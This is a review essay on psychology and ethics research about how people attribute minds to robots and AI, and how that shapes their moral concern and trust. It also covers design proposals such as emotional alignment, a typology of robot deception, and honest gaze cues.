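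Sytsma (2018), in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, considers the objection that people who said Jimmy "saw" red meant only that it detected the colour. Fiala, Arico and Nichols had tested this by letting people choose from several descriptions, including "detected green" and "saw green". Only 28 per cent said that Jimmy saw green. But only 57 per cent said the same of Timmy, an ordinary student who did the same task, which suggests that the list itself discouraged people from choosing "saw green". When Sytsma repeated the test with 90 people, 42 per cent said that Jimmy "saw blue". In a further test, he changed the wording to "saw the blue box", and slightly more than half agreed.

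This dispute is about seeing, which is closer to agency than to experience. Both sides accept that people deny that Jimmy feels pain when they have time to think. Defenders of the AGENCY model argue that people are inclined to attribute pain to Jimmy but overrule this inclination because everyone knows that robots don't feel. Arico and colleagues therefore asked for fast answers in their own experiment, to give people less time to overrule it.

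The reply keeps the model intact but weakens its second step, which seemed to predict a belief and now predicts only a passing inclination. Jimmy is also a poor test of the model, because people read about the robot and looked at a picture but never saw it move or respond to anyone.

Ratings of other robots show the same gap between agency and experience. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom told 116 children aged 4 to 13 and 156 adults about "Drew", who was a boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear. In the story, another boy pushed Drew over and called him a mean name. Participants used a scale from 0 to 3 to rate Drew's mental capacities and how much each act had hurt him.

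| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, rated by adults | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience, rated by adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Hurt, rated by adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Agency, rated by children | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Experience, rated by children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Hurt, rated by children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |

Adults thought the robot had far more agency than the bear, but gave the two almost the same score for experience. If apparent agency led to apparent feeling, the robot should have scored well above the bear on experience too. Children attributed much more feeling to the robot than adults did, but they also attributed a lot to the bear, and some may have been playing along with the story.

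Pauketat and colleagues found more support for the second step. In their first experiment, 254 adults read about Corion, an invented AI assistant that either acted independently or could not even switch itself on. Those who read about the independent version rated Corion's sentience about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale. The story may have contributed to this difference. The independent Corion switches itself on when a cool breeze lowers the temperature, so it seems to have felt the breeze, and the sentience scale covered perceiving with the senses as well as pain.

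In later experiments, the researchers also told participants whether Corion could feel, and independence then had only a slight effect on perceived sentience. People apparently infer feeling from independence mainly when nobody has told them whether the AI feels. Users of real robots usually haven't been told, so the first experiment may be the better guide to what they would think.

Other research on this point conflicts. Pauketat and colleagues cite one study in which people attributed more sentience after watching goal-directed shapes move on a screen, and another in which an AI's autonomy lowered its perceived capacity for pain and pleasure.

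Researchers have hardly ever varied a robot's gaze direction, smoothness of movement or response latency and asked people whether it could feel pain, fear or pleasure. The closest results concern whether a pictured robot has eyes and whether a gesture is directed at someone, and neither isolates any of these three cues.

### From attributed feeling to moral concern

Pauketat and colleagues tested the third step by telling people that Corion could feel. In their second experiment, with 256 participants, this raised Corion's average sentience rating from 6 to 69 out of 100. But agreement with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect" rose by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.054). Agreement that considerations of fairness apply to AIs rose by about 0.4 points (p = 0.036).

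The effect may look small partly because these questions were about robots and AIs in general. A reader could want people to treat Corion well without wanting them to treat every chatbot that way.

In the largest experiment, 1,451 people read descriptions of Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Moral concern was lowest when Corion was neither. Autonomy alone raised it, even though the text said that Corion could not feel, and both qualities together did not reliably raise it more than either alone. People can therefore become more concerned about an apparent agent without first deciding that it feels. Autonomy also made AI seem more harmful, so describing an AI as autonomous can increase fear as well as moral concern.

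Ladak, Harris and Anthis, in *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, compared more features with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. They showed 1,163 Americans 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings and asked which of each pair it would be more wrong to harm. Each person saw seven of eleven features. The table shows how much a being's chance of being chosen rose when it had a feature "to a great extent" instead of "not at all", except where noted.

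| Feature | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 24 |
| Expresses emotions | 22 |
| Recognises emotions in others | 18 |
| Cooperates with humans | 18 |
| Has a humanlike body (compared with no body) | 16 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12 |
| Behaves autonomously | 11 |
| Communicates in human language | 11 |
| Runs a complex program | 9 |
| Uses intelligence (compared with "somewhat") | 8 |

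Beings meant for companionship also had an advantage of 8 to 12 points over those with other purposes.

The result for expressing emotions fits the third step if people took the expression as a sign of feeling. The result for moral judgement fits less well, because moral judgement counts as agency rather than experience, yet it mattered at least as much as emotion here. Perhaps people want to protect a being that behaves well, much as they have less sympathy for one that does harm.

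The experiment ranks features but does not show how much participants cared about the beings. They had to pick one from each pair, so even someone who thought it fine to smash both would have produced a preference. The features were also presented as a list of written phrases, and a robot described as one that "expresses emotions to a great extent" may be much more impressive than a robot that lowers its head and pauses.

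Reinecke and colleagues asked 148 children aged five to ten whether it was okay to mistreat the boy, the robot and the bear. Older children attributed less experience to the robot and found mistreating it more acceptable. A child's rating of experience predicted their answer about mistreatment more strongly than their rating of agency did (coefficients of 0.24 and 0.13). This is what the third step predicts, but it is a correlation. Children may learn as they grow up that robots are machines, and change both their ratings of experience and their answers about mistreatment as a result.

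### Striking a robot

In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) directly tested whether a robot's movement affects how people behave towards it. They showed each of 101 people a Hexbug Nano, a toy robot that looks like an insect. It scurried around for some participants and stayed still for others.

Some participants then read about "Frank", who was friendly but easily distracted, liked red and had been playing with other bugs. Others read an impersonal history of an "object" that had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly since. A third group read nothing. The experimenter then handed participants a mallet, told them to strike the robot and timed how long they took to do so.

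People hesitated for about as long after seeing the robot move in a lifelike way (4.8 seconds on average) as after seeing it still (5.1 seconds). They hesitated longer when given a story, averaging 5.4 seconds with the story about Frank and 6.1 with the impersonal history, compared with 3.5 with no story. This effect was clear only for the still robot, where a story raised the average from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds (p < 0.004). For the moving robot, the average was 4.4 seconds without a story and 5.1 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

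The stories mattered most to people high in empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion for others. Overall, the half with higher scores hesitated for 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for the other half. Among people who saw the still robot, empathic concern correlated with longer hesitation if they had read a story (0.37) but not if they hadn't (−0.12). This makes it less likely that people hesitated only because they were worried about breaking something valuable.

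Darling and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement did not have the expected effect. Some participants disliked insects, so the robot's scurrying may have made them keener to strike it. The stories may also have led people to expect more than the toy could do. A third possibility is that the stories themselves led people to imagine movement, since both describe a robot that gets around and escapes. Participants who saw the still robot could imagine this without being disappointed by how the toy actually moved.

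The experiment is good evidence that what people hear about a robot can outweigh how it moves, at least for a very simple robot. It cannot show whether people hesitated because they thought the robot would feel the blow, since Darling and colleagues did not measure whether people attributed feeling to it.

In an earlier, rougher experiment, *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) varied how well a robot responded. They gave 25 students a flashlight and a small crawling robot with two light sensors. The "smart" robot followed the light, while the "stupid" one had one sensor turned down to its minimum and wandered. After three minutes, a computer announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence, and the experimenter gave the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot.

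Students hit the smart robot an average of 3.4 times and the stupid one 9.6 times (p = 0.045). Several were unhappy about it, and one protested, "This is inhumane!" Bartneck and colleagues conclude that the robot's intelligence affected how destructively people behaved.

However, students who hit the robot fewer times were not necessarily more merciful. The experimenter repeated the order until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out, so a student who hit harder would have needed fewer hits. Damage to the robots did not differ reliably between the two conditions. The researchers had also meant to time the students' hesitation, which would have been more informative, but the camera recorded no sound. In a pre-test, people did not find a milder version of the stupid robot any less intelligent than the smart one.

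Even if the result is sound, it doesn't test the second step, and neither does Darling and colleagues'. The students rated the robot's intelligence, not its capacity to feel.

### When the harm comes first

In the three steps, people first see a mind in a robot and then care what happens to it. Seeing someone harm a robot may reverse this order. In experiments by Adrian Ward and colleagues in 2013, people attributed more mind to a corpse, a person in a vegetative state and a robot when someone harmed them on purpose. Küster and colleagues call this the harm-made mind effect. In their explanation, people understand a moral wrong as involving two minds, one that intends the harm and one that suffers it, so when they see a cruel act, they infer a suffering mind in the victim.

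Seeing a robot treated kindly may have a similar effect. Ladak and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which seeing someone help a damaged robot led people to attribute more mind to it and feel more moral concern for it. Perhaps people infer what a robot is like partly from how others treat it.

Küster and colleagues looked for the harm-made mind effect in videos of Boston Dynamics robots and did not find it. Viewers did not generally rate a robot higher for pain, experience, agency or consciousness when it was struck or pushed. They even rated the doglike Spot as less conscious when a person mistreated it. They thought the humanoid Atlas deserved more compassion and protection when it was mistreated (p = 0.002), but their ratings of its consciousness did not reliably change.

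The videos may have been a poor test. Spot opened a door only in the clip without mistreatment, and that feat may have hidden any effect of mistreatment. In addition, the people with hockey sticks were engineers testing the robots' balance, so viewers may not have seen the cruel intention that is supposed to make people perceive a victim.

Videos with more obvious malice raise the same difficulty about feeling. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one 35-second clip of a robot being abused. The clips showed a person breaking the legs off a six-legged "spider", people kicking over a two-legged robot, or people hitting, shoving and taunting a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. Self-reported anger averaged 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the Unitree. Only the two-legged robot elicited reliably more guilt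 than the spider. Software that read facial expressions through webcams also detected the most anger for that robot.

Yang and colleagues attribute these differences to how humanlike the robots were. But the robots also differed in how they moved and how they were abused, and a robot that staggers and gets up again may arouse more sympathy than one that lies there losing legs. The paper also calls the third robot, the Unitree, a humanoid in some places and an animal-like, four-legged robot in others, so it is unclear which kind of body it had.

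Participants' comments are more useful here than their ratings. Many insisted that the robot felt nothing but still objected to the attack. Their objections reflected concern about the attacker rather than moral concern for the robot itself. One wrote that someone who mistreats a robot "likely also would want to treat people poorly".

Harm can therefore complicate the simple chain from apparent agency to apparent feeling to moral concern in two ways. Anger at an attacker may lead people to attribute feeling to the robot, in which case a correlation between feeling and concern does not show which came first. Or anger may produce the concern directly, without any attribution of feeling. To separate these possibilities, researchers could vary a robot's gaze, ask people what they think it can feel, and only then show someone mistreating it. If gaze changed people's reactions only when it had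 first changed the feeling they attributed, that would be fairly strong evidence for the chain.

Küster and colleagues connect their result to relational ethics, the view that a thing's moral status depends on how people relate to it more than on properties such as consciousness. David Gunkel, one of the view's main proponents, is a co-author of the paper. The study's data concern how people assign moral status and do not settle whether a robot's treatment warrants concern.

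### Hesitation, empathy, principle and cost

"Moral concern" covers several responses in these experiments, and a person can have one without the others. A person may hesitate to strike a robot because the order is strange. Another may feel sorry for the robot but still think it has no claim to protection, as people who called their sympathy for the spider "irrational" seemed to think. Others may say that robots deserve respect without giving up anything for one.

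| Experiment | How people met the robot or AI | Response measured | Attributed feeling measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | In person | Hits and damage | No |
| Darling and colleagues | In person | Hesitation, with general tendency to empathise | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Video | Anger, guilt and comments | Not on a scale |
| Küster and colleagues | Video | Stated moral standing | Yes |
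| Ladak and colleagues | Written profiles | Which being is worse to harm | No |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Written description | Stated moral standing of AIs in general | Yes |
| Reinecke and colleagues | Illustrated stories | Stated moral standing, and a real cost to children | Yes |

People were asked what a robot could feel only in the experiments that used videos, pictures or text, not in the two where they handled a real robot.

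Only Reinecke and colleagues measured willingness to give something up for a robot. They gave four tokens at a time to 151 children aged five to ten, who could keep them to exchange for a prize or give them to a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. The children gave the robot reliably more than they gave the rock, but not reliably less than they gave the boy. Older children were less generous to the robot relative to the boy, and children who attributed more agency or experience to a recipient gave it more.

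That is the best evidence here that attributing a mind to something goes with making a real sacrifice for it, but some children gave tokens to the rock too. The children chose in front of an experimenter and may have wanted to look generous. Reinecke and colleagues had also planned to run the game with adults but did not.

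## Trust in a robot that seems to have a mind

A robot that seems to have a mind may also seem worth relying on. Trusting a robot means being willing to rely on it when doing so could lead to harm or loss. Letting a robot carry hot soup past a toddler takes more trust than letting it carry an empty box, because spilled soup could burn the child.

People can trust a robot's competence without trusting its intentions. For example, a patient may expect a pharmacy robot to count pills perfectly but suspect that its maker programmed it to recommend the expensive brand. A robot may seem more competent if it appears to notice and plan, and better intentioned if it appears to care.

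Calibration is how closely people's reliance on a robot matches its reliability. A nurse overtrusts a robot if she never checks it even though it often brings the wrong medicine, and undertrusts it if she recounts every tray even though it hasn't made a mistake in years. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) call trust justified when a robot's abilities meet people's expectations and it communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour.

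Some cues affect trust by giving people useful information. If a robot always looks at the part it is about to grasp, a co-worker who sees it look at the wrong part has time to stop it. Other cues impress people without showing that the robot is competent. An arm that moves smoothly may look carefully engineered, but that doesn't show it can tell one pill from another. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) includes the smoothness of a robot's movement, calculated from its squared jerk, among the indicators of how much a person trusts it. Smoothness did not reliably raise trust in the tic-tac-toe experiment with Baxter, but if it does raise trust, it could do so even for a robot that does its job badly.

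### A car called Iris

*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) describes the best-known experiment on attributed mind and trust, in which 100 people used a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. The second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features and what was about to happen. The third had the same self-driving car, but it was given the name Iris and a female gender, and a recorded human voice gave the explanations.

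On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. Waytz and colleagues measured how much each participant's heart rate rose, and 42 students watched videos of the participants and rated how startled each one looked. The researchers combined the two into a measure of "behavioural trust", reasoning that people who trusted the car would stay calmer.

| Average score | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car called Iris |
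|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed mind (0–10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Self-reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Liking | −0.49 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Blame for the crash | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

All the scores except attributed mind are standardised, so zero is about average. People with Iris, the self-driving car with a name and voice, stayed calmer than people with the nameless self-driving car (p = 0.001) and blamed their car less for an accident that the other driver had clearly caused (p = 0.03). They did not report reliably more trust (p = 0.14). Both self-driving cars had the same abilities, so the name and voice were no reason to expect Iris to drive better.

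However, a friendly voice might calm someone who would still rather steer than rely on the car. The heart-rate and startle measures also correlated at only 0.28. Waytz and colleagues do not report how often people handed over control, which would have measured reliance more directly.

### Following a faulty guide

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) measured a choice. A robot led each of 26 people to a room, and it guided half of them badly. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. A hidden researcher steered it into the wrong room and twice around a circle before it reached the right room.

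While the participants were in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted doorway they had entered through. All 26 participants followed the robot.

Some volunteers followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it had broken down. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most did not leave the way they had come in.

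The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes, though they may have felt they had nothing to lose. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports the researchers' doubts that people believed they were in real danger, and adds that they may have wanted to be polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

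The study is therefore strong evidence that people will follow a robot that has performed badly, and somewhat weaker evidence that they would trust it with their lives. It doesn't show that people followed the robot because it seemed to have a mind, since the researchers varied how well it performed and not how much of a mind it seemed to have. The words on the robot's side may have been enough on their own to make people follow it.

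### Learning when to rely on a robot's gaze

People can be more discerning when they learn immediately whether a robot was right. In *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action* (Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues, 2026), 49 people sat opposite iCub and sorted coloured cubes into two bins. The correct bin depended on which of two bars on a screen contained more of the cube's colour, and on hard trials the bars were almost the same. Before the person could move, iCub turned its head and eyes towards one bin. It looked at the correct bin on 80 per cent of trials for one group and on half the trials for the other. People gained or lost points for each answer and learned the result immediately.

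| Trial | Errors when iCub was usually right | Errors when iCub was right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, iCub looked at the correct bin | 16% | 20% |
| Hard, iCub looked at the wrong bin | 31% | 22% |
| Easy, iCub looked at the correct bin | 3% | 4% |
| Easy, iCub looked at the wrong bin | 4% | 5% |

iCub's gaze had a reliable effect only when the robot was usually right and the trial was hard. People in that group made nearly twice as many errors when it looked at the wrong bin, which is good evidence that they were relying on it. They were also selective, since they ignored iCub when they could easily see the answer for themselves.

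This selective reliance did not help them much. If iCub was right equally often on hard and easy trials, people with the reliable robot got about 19 per cent of hard trials wrong overall (0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 31), compared with 21 per cent in the other group. Had they always followed the robot, they would have got 20 per cent wrong. People were already about as accurate as iCub, so its advice could not improve their accuracy much unless they knew when it was likely to be wrong.

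In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) studied what happens when a usually reliable cue fails. People predicted where an industrial robot's arm would move while the robot's screen showed eyes, arrows or no cue. Reliable eyes drew people's attention to the target sooner and helped them predict it faster. Partway through, the eyes and arrows briefly indicated the wrong target.

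When the cues became incorrect, participants immediately began looking less at the screen and more at the arm, according to *Can Robots Communicate Intention with a Simple Glance?*, a summary by Pupil Labs, whose eye-tracking glasses they wore. Trust fell sharply, then gradually recovered once the cues were correct again. A second study found the same pattern.

These people adjusted quickly, unlike those who followed the evacuation robot. They could watch the arm instead of the screen and saw within moments whether a cue had been wrong, whereas people in a smoky hallway can't check an exit before they walk to it.

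### Attention that makes up for mistakes

People may keep relying on an attentive robot when its performance should make them cautious. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students each take turns with a robot dog, operated by a hidden researcher, to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them crack a code. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed to. With some students it behaved attentively, following them around, dancing when they found a useful cube and lowering its head when they didn't. With others it kept its distance and ignored them.

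Each student then solved nine visual puzzles. Before the student chose, the dog stood next to the answer it recommended, and five of its recommendations were wrong. Among students whose dog had searched badly, those with an attentive dog copied more of its wrong answers than the others did (p = 0.05), and about as many as students whose dog had searched well. Students' ratings of how much they trusted the dog's abilities showed the same pattern more clearly (p < 0.001).

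In interviews, some students took the dog's attention as a sign of ability. One said, "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is." Others sympathised with its mistakes because they had made mistakes themselves. The first group inferred competence from apparent agency, while the second group's response had more to do with feeling close to the dog.

The dog danced only for useful cubes, which showed that it could tell which cubes mattered, even if it was bad at finding them. But this was little evidence of whether it could solve abstract puzzles, which the researchers had warned everyone it was still learning to do.

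Manor and colleagues suggest that a warehouse robot could use gaze, leaning and cheerful gestures to maintain a worker's trust despite occasional errors. This might prevent undertrust, such as giving up on a good robot after one mistake, but it could also stop the worker from checking a robot that needs it.

### When humanlike cues don't help

In several experiments, humanlike cues did not increase trust. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025) reports an earlier study with 42 people, in which eyes helped people spot an industrial robot's target sooner but did not significantly affect their trust or how well they predicted its movements. *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots* reports a similar result from a virtual assembly game with 65 players. Trust rose as people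 worked with the robot but did not differ significantly between its humanlike and mechanical versions.

People may also like humanlike behaviour more than they trust it. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people judged how humanlike a robot's handwriting movements were. They then rated their preference for humanlike behaviour at an average of 3.76 out of 5 and their trust in it at 3.24.

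A robot that seems to have good intentions doesn't necessarily have more influence either. Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, sat 17 people between two robot heads. One related pictures to human experience, saying, for instance, how wonderful it is to have someone to take care of you. The other commented on things like the colours. People looked more at the first robot and rated it as more loyal, but when they picked words to describe other pictures, they showed no clear preference for its advice.

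When both robots disagreed with the word people had chosen for a picture, people changed their answer about a quarter of the time. The researchers had deliberately picked pictures that either word could describe, so people lost nothing by changing their answer, which makes the experiment a better test of conformity than of trust.

Response delays did not reliably change trust ratings in Tan and colleagues' chatbot study, and there is little evidence on whether they affect reliance. *Gaze and movement adaptation in response to delayed robotic movement during turn-taking* tested robot delays of 4 and 10 seconds, but measured where people looked and how they rated the interaction, not whether they relied on the robot.

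Higher expectations could also make an error more disappointing. Manor and colleagues cite an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which trust fell more when a reliable robot became unreliable than when a robot had performed badly throughout. Trust in a humanlike robot might fall similarly if its manner led people to expect too much, but Desai and colleagues varied their robot's performance, not its manner.

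The review *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* describes a study in which older adults liked a robot that behaved warmly and touched them, but their trust in it dropped significantly when it made a mistake with medication. This seems to conflict with the robot dog experiment. However, people may forgive a friendly robot's errors only when those errors can do little harm, and a wrong pill can do far more harm than a wrong answer to a puzzle.

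### A mind or a likeable machine

Waytz and colleagues argue that people trusted Iris more because they attributed more mind to it. In their analysis, attributed mind statistically accounted for the link between the type of car and trust. But they measured mind partly by asking how smart the car was and how well it could anticipate events and plan a route, and rating a car highly on these is close to saying that it can drive. The analysis also included the ordinary car, so part of the link may reflect the difference between a car that can drive itself and one that can't.

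How much people liked the car doesn't explain the result well either. They liked the two self-driving cars about equally (p = 0.55) but were calmer in Iris. The voice may have calmed them without making them like the car more.

Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Robots*, found more support for liking. They showed 106 people a human hand, a humanlike robotic hand or a gripper pointing at one of two boxes, and tracked whether people looked at that box before an object appeared. People used the pointing of either hand to anticipate the object, but not the gripper's. Their reported trust in the hand or gripper did not predict how much they used its pointing.

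Perceived intelligence and likeability were the strongest predictors of trust ratings, ahead of how humanlike or alive the hand or gripper seemed. This suggests that looking alive isn't enough to earn trust. The result doesn't show that liking causes trust, because people gave all these ratings after the task, and a good general impression could have raised all of them. Perceived intelligence is also hard to separate from competence, as it was with Iris.

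A robot's apparent mind is a plausible cause of trust in its competence, but none of these experiments separates that effect from the effects of liking the robot or seeing evidence of its ability. A better test would compare a perceptive but rude robot with a pleasant but oblivious one. Both would give equally accurate advice, and people would lose money whenever they followed bad advice. People should follow the rude robot more often if their reliance depends on how much of a mind a robot seems to have, and the pleasant one more often if it depends on how much they like the robot.

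## What a robot's movement, gaze and timing should convey

A designer can make a robot look attentive or distressed whether or not it notices or feels anything. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) argue that artificial systems should elicit emotional reactions that fit the systems' capacities and moral status. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, as a cat does and a car does not.

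### Reactions that fit the robot

Schwitzgebel and Sebo assume that sentience and agency together are enough for moral status. By agency they mean really acting on desires and preferences, not just appearing to. They also assume that stronger feelings generally call for stronger reactions from others, and that good states call for positive reactions and bad states for negative ones. A robot in agony would warrant more distress from people than a robot in mild discomfort would.

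These premises only establish which reactions are fitting. The conclusion about design also depends on the practical premise that people tend to act on their emotions. If they do, a misleading design can lead them to harm themselves, other people or the robot. Readers who prefer another theory of moral status can substitute it. The policy applies even if no robot is ever sentient, in which case designers should avoid eliciting reactions that only sentient beings warrant.

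People overshoot when they respond to a robot as if it had more capacity for welfare, or a higher moral status, than it has. For example, a pet robot that feels nothing might droop and gaze up at its owner until he buys it an upgrade with money his daughter needs for the dentist.

A design can also undershoot, making people less concerned for a robot than they should be. For example, a sentient warehouse robot might badly want to go on existing but have no face or voice, so that a worker asked to confirm its deletion does so without hesitating.

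A design can also prompt the wrong kind of reaction. If a sentient robot bounces and wags whenever its owner orders it to work through the night, the owner will think it is happy, even if it is miserable.

A label may not correct these reactions. Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe a system with an expressive face and a sign stating that it is not sentient. Users may believe the sign and still feel the system is sentient. The policy allows for fiction and role play, since people can mourn a character in a game without lasting confusion. Their ordinary attitudes should return when the game is over.

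When a robot appears to have a mental state it lacks, designers also shouldn't always fix the mismatch by giving it that state. If a robot only seems to suffer when someone kicks it, giving it the capacity to suffer would make people's sympathy appropriate, but it would also create suffering.

### When moral status is uncertain

To apply the policy, designers need to know what moral status a robot has. Experts disagree about this, partly over values, such as whether something that acts on preferences but feels nothing matters for its own sake, and partly over facts, such as whether sentience requires a body.

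Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that a robot's design should convey any uncertainty about its mind, rather than make users confident that it ranks somewhere between a toaster and a dog. If a robot is likely to have agency but unlikely to be sentient, its design should suggest agency but not sentience.

That may be easier with adults than with children, who attributed a lot of both to the robot in Reinecke and colleagues' story. Pauketat and colleagues' experiments suggest that even a design that conveys only agency could prompt some moral concern.

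In *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status*, Schwitzgebel recommends against creating systems whose sentience or moral standing is unclear, where this can be avoided. The owner of such a robot would risk either wronging it by treating it as property or wasting sacrifices on something with no needs.

This advice is easier to follow for cues such as a whimper, which a designer can leave out, than for capacities. Developers may give a robot memory, goals and ways of monitoring itself because these make it more useful, and nobody may be able to say when its moral standing became debatable.

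### What counts as deception

Amanda and Noel Sharkey hold that creating the illusion of mental states in a robot is inherently deceptive, because robots have no thoughts or experiences (cited in Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025, *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*). Tom Sorell and Heather Draper define deception more narrowly, and consider a robot deceptive only if its design explicitly misleads people into believing that it is a real human or animal.

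Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger worry about "dishonest anthropomorphism", the use of humanlike cues to give a false impression of what a robot is doing. *Robot Betrayal*, by Danaher, explains their concern that such cues trigger expectations automatically. Someone who sees a robot's eyes turn away expects not to be watched, and a company could exploit this by recording them with a camera hidden elsewhere on the robot. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from humans.

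Danaher counts a robot's signal as deceptive if it violates the expectations people normally attach to such a signal and this serves some further purpose, either the robot's own or somebody else's. He distinguishes three kinds:

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot misleads patients about their health to sell them treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks, as when a robot that cannot see appears to look at someone.
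- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or state that the robot has, as when it averts its eyes but keeps filming.

Danaher is most worried about hidden state deception, especially by companion robots. Someone who has shared years of jokes and confidences with a robot has reason to expect loyalty, so secret filming would be a betrayal as well as an invasion of privacy. He thinks superficial state deception, which troubles many critics most, usually isn't deception.

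### Consistent behaviour as evidence of moral status

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher defends a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. It holds that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that people agree has significant moral status, they should give the robot the same status. He argues that robots can behave this way, so they can merit moral status.

Danaher accepts that an animal's moral status may ultimately depend on its sentience. But nobody can observe another being's sentience directly, so people judge that a dog is in pain because it yelps and recoils. He argues that if such behaviour is good enough evidence for a dog, people must either accept it for a robot too or reconsider relying on it for the dog.

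Danaher says that a single cue, such as a pair of painted eyes, should not convince anyone that a robot can see. People should check whether it can also describe how they look, name the colours they are wearing and follow them around the room with its gaze. They should look for more than one cue in humans too, since a friend who limps into the office one day and sprints down the street the next was probably faking the limp.

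The philosopher Michael Hauskeller objects that if a robot's programming explains its behaviour, we have no good reason to believe that the behaviour expresses anything. Danaher replies that parents might one day use genetic engineering to design their children, who would still have full moral status.

This reply shows that being designed does not rule out moral status, but not that a whimper is good evidence of pain when someone installed it because it sounds like pain. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a robot can feel pain. If 90 per cent of robots that can feel pain whimper when struck, and only 1 per cent of other robots do, hearing a whimper should raise the person's estimate to about 48 per cent. But if manufacturers install the whimper in 90 per cent of both kinds, the estimate should stay at 1 per cent.

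*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) argues that the strongest version of ethical behaviourism relies on inference to the best explanation. If so, how a robot works matters, because it may explain the robot's whimper better than pain does. Danaher could perhaps accept this. He already counts brain activity as behaviour because scientists can observe it, and engineers can likewise observe what triggers a whimper.

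People on both sides of this dispute could accept the more modest rule that each cue should correspond to a real state of the robot. For example, a robot should look at a cup only if its software has selected that cup. This rule does not require a theory of consciousness, and it is easiest to test on pairs of cues that look alike but have different causes.

### Eyes that show what the robot is attending to

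In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) built a robot that follows this rule literally. Its eyes appear on a screen on a movable head, and each pupil shows a mirror image of whatever the robot is attending to. When it is about to put a bottle on a red plate, for example, the plate appears in its eyes.

Thirty-three people, mainly students and researchers in engineering and the natural sciences, told the robot to put a can or a bottle on one of two plates. They had to say "stop" if it made a mistake. The researchers made the robot pick up the wrong object in a third of the trials and choose the wrong plate in another third. Everyone used the robot with and without the reflections, and nobody explained the eyes to them.

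| Average result | With reflections | Without reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of how well the robot let them follow its processing | 4.90 | 3.42 |
| Time to stop the robot when it took the wrong object | 4.66 s | 5.52 s |
| Time to stop the robot when it chose the wrong plate | 14.58 s | 15.76 s |
| User experience (−3 to +3) | 1.84 | 0.48 |

The reflections improved both ratings (p < 0.001) and helped people stop the robot sooner overall (p < 0.05), though only by about a second. They could have helped more, because when the robot was going to use the wrong plate, the quickest person with reflections stopped it after 4.3 seconds, while nobody without them stopped it before 14.1 seconds. Most people seemed to notice the wrong plate in the robot's eyes but waited until the arm's movement confirmed the mistake. Krüger and colleagues suggest that people could see what the robot was looking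 at but not why, since it might just have been scanning the table.

The experiment shows that people can use a more precise honest cue without training. It doesn't compare honest eyes with dishonest ones, because the robot looked at the same things in both conditions. Even these eyes may mislead people, because the robot finds objects with a camera mounted above it, and covering its eyes would not stop it from seeing.

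### Eyes that only seem to watch

Kadem (2026), in *Perception Is All You Need*, proposes a cardboard robot that costs less than a dollar and appears to watch people, although it cannot see. Each eye is a hollow cone with a pupil painted at its deepest point. Because the brain expects faces to bulge outwards, people tend to see a hollow mask as a normal face, and it seems to turn to follow them as they move. Kadem expects hollow eyes to have the same effect from more than half a metre away, but has not yet tested the robot with users.

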